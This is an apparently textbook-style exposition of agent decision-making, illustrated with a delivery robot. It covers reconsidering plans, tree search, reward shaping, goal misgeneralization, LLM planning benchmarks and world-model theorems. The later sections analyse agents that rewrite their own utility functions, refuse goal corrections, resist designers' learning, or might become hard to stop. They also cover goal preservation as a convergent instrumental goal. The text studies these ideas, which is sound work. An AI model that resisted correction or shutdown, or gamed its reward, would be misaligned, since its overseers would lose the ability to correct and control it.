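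This example isn't a general argument for delay, because waiting can be irreversible too. With 2 hours left, waiting an hour means the robot can no longer take the road, and its chance of success drops to 0.608 even with the report. With 3 hours left, waiting is better if the chance of the bridge closing during that hour is below 0.70. Whether to wait therefore depends on what the agent will learn, what it can still do with that knowledge, and what it loses in the meantime.

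### When to keep a plan and when to reconsider

An agent that reconsidered everything after each observation would never miss a reason to change its mind, but the world might change while it was thinking. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) set out to solve this problem.

One proposal is that an agent should commit to its plans and use them to limit what it thinks about. Once it has adopted a goal, it ignores new options that conflict with that goal, unless one looks important enough at first sight to trigger an override. A delivery robot on its way to the bridge would ignore a request to collect an ordinary parcel on the other side of town, but might stop to consider an urgent request from a hospital. This strategy, known as *filtering*, will sometimes make the agent miss a better option, so whether it helps overall is partly an empirical question.

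*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for studying how agents choose in a changing world. A robot moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes to score points, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses. The experimenter can also change how the robot manages its reasoning. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best approach to depend largely on the environment.

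In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Their experiments showed that committing to a plan can be effective.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld. Agents in the original had little to deliberate about, because they had only one kind of goal and always got the same score for a given hole. In the new version, they also had to keep themselves fuelled and build stockpiles of tiles, and they scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

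More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank, but it never became negative.

Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has enough time to think about them. In a faster world, unnecessary thinking does more harm. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks, so missing a good opportunity also does more harm. At the fastest setting, both agents scored too badly for a useful comparison.

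In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge set the time needed for planning to 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their world was simpler than Pollack's because an agent scored just by reaching a hole. The bold agent replanned only after finishing its plan, while the cautious agent replanned before every move.

They added an *adaptive* agent, which decides when to reconsider. It treats deliberation as another action, which it takes when the expected benefit is greater than that of carrying on. In practice, it divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated, and reconsiders if its current hole is further away than the result. For example, with an average distance of 10 squares and two new holes expected, the agent would keep going towards a hole 4 squares away but reconsider if the hole were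 6 squares away.

When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slowly changing worlds. The cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent's score fell the most, because it planned after every move. The adaptive and bold agents then scored about the same, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

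The cautious agent's success in fast worlds may seem to conflict with Pollack's finding that commitment never hurt. The likely reason is that thinking cost her agents time, whereas the cautious agent did well in fast worlds when its planning was free. If thinking costs nothing, reconsidering is a kind of free information, and by Good's theorem an ideal agent could not expect to lose by it. (The cautious agent still lost to the bold one in slow worlds, so it evidently wasn't ideal.)

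Schut and Wooldridge also found that the adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. They explain that more can change during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. But the agent's rule has no term for planning time, so the result may be partly an artefact of the rule. They also told the agent how often holes appear, and that rate never changed during a run. In a more realistic world, an agent would have to learn the rate, and might learn it too late.

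### When the model is wrong

Bayes' rule moves probability among the possibilities an agent already gives some probability. If the agent gives the truth a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents in this position. Their agent assigns probabilities to *causal models*, each of which is a set of equations for how some variables determine others. The agent sets some variables, observes the results, and multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave the observation. This method fails when every model the agent considers possible gave the observation zero probability, because all the products are then zero.

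One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People hunted the snakes, as he expected, but they also bred them for the bounty, and many of those snakes escaped. In the paper's version, the snake population starts at 1. The governor's model predicts that the bounty will reduce it to 0, but it rises to 2. He expects a utility of −1 from the bounty, compared with −2 from offering none, but gets −5.

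The governor's model can't explain the rise, so he has to replace the model instead of adjusting his confidence in it. Halpern and colleagues represent this with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies in advance what the agent would believe after any observation, including those it considers impossible. After the unexpected rise, the governor switches to the model specified for that case, which includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty.

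This describes a change of mind but doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how the governor thinks of breeding in the first place. The true model is his fallback only because the example is set up that way. Halpern and colleagues say openly that they treat the fallback beliefs as the analyst's model of how the agent will behave, and don't assume that the agent has them in mind beforehand.

Many mistakes in a model never lead to an observation that the model ruled out. The delivery robot's model treats the bridge's closing as an exogenous change, with probability 0.2 each hour whatever the robot does. Suppose that robots are heavy enough to trip a sensor that closes the bridge behind them. Each closure is possible under the robot's model. But if the bridge closed within an hour of 9 out of 10 crossings, the model would have given a probability of about 4 in a million to at least that many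 closures. The robot can notice the mistake only if it checks how well its model predicts, and compares hours after a crossing with other hours.

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule still needs that check. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right and considers two models. In one, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. In fact, left and right each pay off 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, its results fit the second model, so it switches to left. Its results then fit the first model, so it eventually switches back, and this goes on forever. A tally would show 50% on both sides, a combination neither model predicts, but the agent only compares the two models with each other.

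An agent can also act in a way that hides its mistake. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the belief seems right. Skipping the ritual once would refute it, but the tribe is certain that this would be a disaster and that they would learn nothing from it. The paper calls this a *steady state*, in which the agent's best choice by its own beliefs never produces evidence that changes those beliefs.

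The paper's remedy is an agent that knows it may be missing something, even though it can't say what. For each option $a$, the agent estimates a probability $\xi(a)$ that the result will be something its models can't explain. It also estimates a value $v^*$ for making such a discovery. The option is then worth

$$\xi(a)\, v^* + (1 - \xi(a)) \times (\text{its value according to the agent's models})$$

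For example, let $v^*$ be 0.5. A familiar option with a value of 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of a surprise is worth 0.86. An unfamiliar one with a value of 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of a surprise is worth 0.42, so the agent chooses the familiar option. If the familiar option's value were 0.2, it would be worth 0.23 and the agent would try the unfamiliar one. Halpern and colleagues note that the prospect of a surprise matters only when the known options are poor.

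This would help an agent whose plans are visibly failing, but probably not the tribe, which is satisfied because the sun keeps rising. The agent also has to guess $\xi$ and $v^*$, and the paper gives no method for guessing them well. A designer could instead have the agent occasionally vary its actions where a mistake would do little harm, and record how its predictions turn out.

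## Choosing when there are too many possibilities to calculate

Working back from the deadline was easy for the delivery robot, which had 12 states at the depot and at most four options in each. Most problems are far larger. An agent with 10 options at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences of actions. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. This count excludes policies, which can respond to what happens along the way.

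Backward induction saves work by calculating each state's prospects only once, however many sequences lead there. But 60 yes-or-no variables give more than $10^{18}$ states, so a table of every state's prospects is also too large to calculate. The agent then has to find a good option without looking at most of the possibilities, and it usually can't be sure it has found the best one.

### Differences and subgoals

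One of the oldest methods is *means-ends analysis*. The agent looks for a difference between its present situation and the goal, and then for an action that reduces that kind of difference. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the General Problem Solver, a program that worked this way. If the action it picked needed conditions that didn't yet hold, the program made those conditions its next subgoal and applied the same method to them.

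*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run of the program on a logic problem. Near the end, the program has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ, picks a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", checks that the rule fits, and applies it. The result matches the target, so the program stops. Earlier, it had dropped a different rule because that rule led to a subgoal no easier than one it already had.

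Suppose the delivery robot used this method, and its programmer had listed a full battery as a condition for driving. The parcel is in the wrong place, driving would fix that, driving needs a full battery, and charging fills the battery. The robot arrives at "charge, then drive" without considering any other sequence. With 1 hour left, it would choose the same plan and miss the deadline, because the method doesn't compare how likely plans are to work.

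Subgoals shorten a search by splitting it into parts. If the agent knows a state that a good plan passes through after 10 of the 20 steps, it can search for a path to that state and then for a path from there to the goal. It then has $10^{10} + 10^{10}$ sequences to check, which takes about 20 seconds at a billion per second. Subgoals every 5 steps reduce the number to 400,000.

The saving depends on having the right subgoals. A good plan may not pass through the chosen state. The subgoal also has to include everything that matters later, since a robot whose subgoal is only to reach the bridge may get there with a flat battery. In some problems, a designer can supply suitable subgoals. In reinforcement learning, as Amir and colleagues note, people often treat states with a high estimated value as subgoals.

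### Sampling the tree

*Monte Carlo tree search* estimates how good an option is by simulating what might follow. The program builds a tree of the choices and chance events it has tried, and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the tree by choosing options that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Play on from there with a quick rule, such as choosing at random, until the outcome is settled.
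4. Record the outcome at every choice along the path.

When the time runs out, the program takes the option it has tried most often. A common rule for the first step, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, picks the option with the highest value of

$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of runs that have passed through state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that took option $a$, and $W(s,a)$ is the number that took $a$ and succeeded. The first term is the option's success rate so far. The second is a bonus for options with few runs, and the constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts.

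Suppose the delivery robot is choosing only between crossing now and charging, and has simulated 20 runs. Crossing succeeded in 7 of 12 runs and charging in 4 of 8. With $c = 1$, crossing scores 0.58 + 0.50 = 1.08 and charging scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the next run tries charging even though its success rate is lower.

The estimate for charging is low at first because the third step uses random play. A robot that charged and then chose at random among its available options would deliver about 45% of the time, compared with 60% for crossing at once. As the tree grows, the program learns to take the bridge when it is open and the road when it has closed, and the estimate for charging rises towards 0.90. If the search had stopped too early, the robot would have left on a low battery.

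### Learned models and learned habits

Tree search requires a way to predict what each option leads to. For chess, a programmer can provide this by writing down the rules. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learned to play chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari games without the programmers giving it a model of any of them.

MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns what the system observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates how well things will turn out and which actions look worth trying. A tree search then runs entirely on hidden states and uses the estimated value instead of random play. Training adjusts all three parts so that predicted rewards match actual rewards, predicted values match later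 results, and predicted choices match the ones the search preferred. The hidden state can leave out details that don't affect these predictions, because it doesn't have to contain enough to redraw the screen.

People now call many things a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment changes, models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. MuZero uses the first kind, a learned transition model.

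Errors in such a model add up over a long plan. If each predicted step independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, all 20 steps of a 20-step prediction are right only about 36% of the time. A more extensive search for the best plan can make this worse, since it also tends to find plans that look promising only because the model is wrong about them.

An agent can also do without a model. *Model-free* methods learn from experience which option to take in each state, and when the agent acts, it simply looks up or computes the answer. One such method, Q-learning, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the prospects after each option and corrects it after every step:

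$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward $r$ just received with the highest stored estimate in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the agent moves the old estimate towards the new one. This update is based on the Bellman equation but uses the agent's experience in place of the transition model.

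The drawback of stored estimates is that they adapt slowly when the world changes. Suppose the robot's charger develops a fault and now takes 3 hours, so charging always loses the parcel. A robot that plans with a model needs to correct only one entry, and then it crosses the bridge at once. A robot with stored estimates still has an estimate of 0.90 for charging. With a learning rate of 0.1, this falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and then 0.59, so the robot loses four parcels before crossing looks better. But it takes almost no time to choose, which is an advantage in tasks where time passes while the agent decides.

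Many systems mix the two. MuZero's third part is a learned habit that tells the search where to look first.

### Rewarding steps along the way

Having too many possibilities also makes it hard to learn by trial and error. If only one of the $10^{20}$ sequences reaches the goal, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching it, an agent that starts out acting at random will almost never receive the reward. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

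Badly chosen extra rewards change what the agent should do. Suppose the company gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 for a delivery and an extra 0.3 for every hour at the charger. After the first hour, with the bridge open, leaving is worth 0.95. Charging for another hour is worth 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.12, because the robot can collect the bonus again if the bridge closes. So it stays for a second hour, and its chance of delivering drops from 0.90 to about 0.75.

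In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down.

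To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If all final states have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the company gives a full battery a potential of 0.3 and doesn't discount, the robot gains 0.3 in its first hour at the charger, gains nothing in the second, and loses 0.3 when its trip ends, so it gains nothing overall by staying.

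The potentials of final states need to be set carefully. If a robot sitting at the depot with a full battery kept its potential of 0.3 at the deadline, the company would be rewarding full batteries after all.

Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that for any extra reward on steps that does not have this form, there is some environment where the best policy with the extra reward is not the best one without it. The ideal potential of a state is the agent's prospects from that state. If $\Phi$ is the robot's chance of success in each state, crossing at once scores 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 on average and charging scores 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so the robot could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who already knew the prospects would not need to train the robot, but a rough guess at them can still speed up learning.

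### When a means becomes the end

Even with a correct reward, training can teach an agent to pursue a means for its own sake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching.

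The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying, and left chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, so collecting keys gave more frequent feedback and predicted reward almost as well. Unlike the robot with the charging bonus, this agent earned less of its training reward by pursuing keys, so checking the reward function would not have revealed the problem.

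A little of the right experience can help an agent a lot. In another experiment, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training, and the trained agent ran to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can miss such mistakes. Training maximises the average score only approximately. If situations in which the means does not lead to the end are rare enough, a policy that pursues the means can still score within the usual margin of error.

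Suppose 1 in 100 training parcels is due in 1 hour and the rest in 3 hours. A robot that always charges first loses 0.60 on each urgent parcel and nothing on the others, an average loss of 0.006. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce this robot. It would fail completely at a depot where every parcel was urgent.

They propose training against an adversary that picks the situations where each policy has the most *regret*, meaning how far it scores below the best policy for those situations. The adversary would send the charging robot only urgent parcels, raising its average loss to 0.60. A policy that comes within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best score under any mix of those situations. In their experiments, training methods that approximate this were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed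 too. The guarantee also assumes that the designers can create the situations that would expose a bad policy and that the reward is reliable in them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that a language model trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make the keys-and-chests mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive. Broad training probably does help, for the same reason that the randomly placed coins did. But GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it shows only that the model can work out what the game rewards. A system that can do this could still have learned a habit of doing something else.

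### From an instruction to steps

A language-model agent plans by writing text. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction, a description of the tools it can use and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and a next action. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished or when it reaches a limit.

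Such an agent, told to get a parcel to a customer within 3 hours, might write down three steps: charge, cross the bridge, and hand over the parcel. After charging, it checks the bridge's status, reads that the bridge has closed, and rewrites the remaining steps to use the road. Nobody programmed this change of route in advance, and the agent didn't need to have considered it before learning of the closure.

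However, revising a plan helps only while the agent still has other options. Suppose a robot has 2 hours left and a low battery, and an open bridge closes each hour with probability 0.5. If the robot plans as if the bridge will stay open, it expects charging to be worth 0.95 and starts to charge. If the bridge then closes, the robot has no time to take the road, so revising the plan can't make up for ignoring the risk. With that risk included, charging is worth 0.475 and leaving at once is worth 0.60.

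Researchers have tried to make language models predict the results of their actions before they act. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes several approaches. One uses the model's own reasoning to simulate what each step would lead to. Others train a separate model to predict the next web page or tool response. Still others generate imagined runs and decide in each case how far ahead to look.

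*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to predict an environment's feedback, and argues that an agent with its predictions can in principle do at least as well as one without them. This claim, like Good's theorem about free information, can fail if the predictions take time to generate or the agent trusts bad ones.

### How well current models plan

For several years, studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (February 2025) tested twenty models and found that some could generate the actions a formal planning problem called for. Results since then have overturned the earlier studies' conclusion.

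In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems from eight domains of an international planning competition, such as stacking blocks and routing lifts. Each problem specified the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. The models had to write a complete plan without using tools, and a separate program checked whether it worked. For comparison, they gave conventional planning programs 30 minutes per problem.

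A second version replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect conventional planners, but a model can no longer infer from a word like "truck" what an action probably does.

| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
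| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Corrêa and colleagues used block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, while an earlier benchmark used at most 5.

Recognising familiar puzzles can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight domains despite the scrambled names. But scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four domains and also by seven in the four it never identified.

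The models still perform unevenly across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models also use far more computing power than the conventional planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the scores are better evidence of how quickly this ability has grown than of its limits.

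In these problems, any working plan counted, the model knew the full state, every action worked as described and nothing changed by itself. The delivery robot's problem is much smaller, but its trips are unreliable and a bridge can close. Success on the competition problems shows that a model can put many steps in a workable order, but not that it weighs risks well or can plan fast enough when the world keeps changing. GPT-5 did badly at the latter in tests by Froger and colleagues.

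### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can pursue many different goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. Even if such an agent acts on learned habits, it has in this sense learned how its world works. The result counts against the hope of training a very capable agent without such knowledge, which is in the spirit of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model.

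The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state.

The agent's history and goal determine its action. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its *depth* is the length of the longest series. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate.

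The delivery robot's world breaks the third assumption, because a closed bridge never reopens and a stranded robot stays stranded. So suppose that a keeper reopens the bridge every night and a van brings stranded robots back. We want to find out what the robot's behaviour implies about the chance of 0.2 that the bridge closes in an hour. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Turn the headlights on now, and then wait at the depot for an hour with the bridge open on 100 occasions, of which at most $r$ end with the bridge closed.
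- Leave the headlights off now, and do the same, but with *more* than $r$ of the hours ending with the bridge closed.

The robot can't influence the bridge, so it can only pick the likelier outcome. If $r$ is 5, more than 5 closures are almost certain, and a capable robot leaves its headlights off. If $r$ is 50, it turns them on. When we repeat the question with different values of $r$, we find that an optimal robot switches at 20, the median number of closures. This gives us the probability of 0.2 without our having to look inside the robot. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

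Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat{p}$ of any transition probability $p$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.2, goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. At a failure rate of 0.9, it is at most about 0.18, though greater depth would reduce it. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have learned a good deal. Rare events are an exception, because an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.2 but could hide a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

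The theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which option is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices.

The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

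*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It covers agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and agents that can't observe the full state. It also shows that for agents that don't choose at random, goals offering a choice between just two series are enough.

Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the second extension. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent that can't tell any states apart may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, because the best strategy in his proof is to wander at random after the first step until the required events have happened.

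That strategy also shows how much the theorem depends on the choice of goals. The goals are in effect bets on how often something happens, so it is not very surprising that an agent which reliably picks the better bet encodes the odds somewhere. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and that other kinds of task would probably also work. But a language model that handles many everyday tasks may never have met the condition for any set of goals the proof covers. And a robot that only delivers parcels has one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it, however good it is.

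Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything when it acts. Showing that a system chooses an option because of what it expects the option to do requires further evidence about how the system arrives at its choices.

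## Judging options that change the agent or what it measures

So far, the delivery robot's options have changed its position, its battery or what it knows. Other options change its goal or its sensors. For example, the robot might install a software update, edit its own code or tamper with the sensor that registers a delivery. Before judging such an option, we have to decide whether to use the utility function the robot has now or the one it would have afterwards.

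### One update, two verdicts

Suppose a technician offers the robot an update at the start, with 3 hours left. The update takes no time to install and would make the robot deliver the parcel to a different address, next door to the depot. The robot can reach that address in time with probability 0.99.

| Option | Rated by the present goal | Rated by the goal it would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the update | 0.90 | 0 |
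| Install the update | 0 | 0.99 |

The two columns are based on the same predictions and differ only in which address counts, so better predictions would not determine which column to use.

An agent that judged a change to its goal by the new goal would approve almost any change, provided the new goal was easy to meet. An update that gave the robot the goal of staying in the depot forever would get a perfect score.

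### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits each action into an act in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make essentially any change at any time, and knows what each change will do.

They compare three kinds of agent:

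- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its behaviour as if changing itself made no difference to what it does later.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will act on whatever goal or policy it has adopted.

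In symbols, let $h_k$ be the history of acts and observations up to step $k$, $u_t$ the agent's utility function at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The three agents maximise

$$\text{Hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad \text{Ignorant: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)$$

$$\text{Realistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\dots}\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)$$

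The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ is the policy the agent expects to follow, either its current policy $\pi$ or the policies it will have adopted by then.

Now give the delivery robot one more option, which is to rewrite its utility function so that every state scores 1. Afterwards it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. If it then chose at random at every step, the customer would get the parcel with probability of about 0.37. The agents would rate the robot's options like this:

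| Kind of agent | Refuse any change | Install the new address | Score every state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Realistic | 0.90 | 0 | 0.37 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent. If utility never exceeds 1 at any step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, no policy can achieve a total above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that scores everything 1 reaches this maximum whatever happens. Their example is a chess-playing system that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function with a command. After using the bug, it no longer has any reason to play chess. In the worst case, its only aim is to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent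 to being switched off, and the paper leaves open which would happen.

The ignorant robot is indifferent to whether it installs the new address, so it might do so by accident. It would still expect to reach the customer with probability 0.90, when the true probability is 0. An agent can be ignorant of physical damage in the same way. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock without foreseeing that this would break its computer.

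The realistic robot refuses both changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. Adopting a policy that would do worse after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because that observation has a positive probability, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

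In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had already argued that agents would not choose to change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that he proved only that *some* optimal policy makes no changes, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy.

A realistic agent accepts some changes. For example, when the charger was busy, the robot did better to leave at once because, after waiting, it would have driven off uncharged. An update that made it charge reliably would make waiting the better option (0.648 against 0.60), so a realistic robot would install it. Everitt and colleagues therefore see no need to penalize self-modification in the utility function, which might also block useful changes.

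The theorem is less reassuring if the original goal was wrong. If the company had typed the wrong address, a realistic robot would rate the correction at 0 and refuse it. Everitt and colleagues describe two similar problems. If designers let an agent's utility function change as it learns what they want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop the learning. If they make an agent occasionally try unpromising options to improve its model, it may remove that behavior, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

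### Why an agent might protect its goal

The realistic agent behaves as Stephen Omohundro predicted in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. An agent is more likely to promote its present goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the example of an agent that maximises the number of paperclips. If it switched to minimising them, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the switch. Since the argument depends little on what the goal is, these writers count goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal, one that would help agents with most final goals.

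Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An agent routinely changes its subgoals when it learns something. If the robot's final goal were to deliver parcels wherever the company wants them, a corrected address would be new information, and the robot would have a reason to accept it.

He also thinks that keeping its goal can matter more to a software agent than surviving. If a robot has an identical twin at the depot that can deliver the same parcel, it might lose nothing by being scrapped, but it would lose a great deal if somebody changed both robots' goals.

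Bostrom gives four reasons why an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Others may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. It could then gain by adopting keeping its promises as a final goal and letting them verify this.
- Others may care what its goals are, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate them.
- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
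- Part of a utility function may cost more to store than it is worth, if the situations it covers hardly ever arise.

In all four cases the present goal still does the judging, and favours the change.

This kind of calculation needs care because standard planning methods assume that the goal stays fixed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* values each position in a decision tree on the assumption that the agent will keep maximising the same utility function. Using that method for the robot after the address update would give 0.90, repeating the ignorant agent's mistake.

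### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Claims about convergent instrumental goals rely only on means-rationality.

Before the robot installs the new address, its goal is to reach the customer, and it has not yet failed. Afterwards, it ignores the customer, but reaching the customer is no longer its goal. According to Southan and colleagues, the robot never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

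This fits the wide-scope reading of the coherence norm, under which an agent may comply by giving up the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, one objection to that reading is that it treats the different ways of complying as symmetrical.

Southan stresses on the forum LessWrong that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues only that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, and doesn't predict that AI systems will drop theirs. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so can be perfectly rational.

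A critic in the discussion responds by adapting one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at the moment she decides not to, because she still wants the wall painted and pressing the button is a necessary means.

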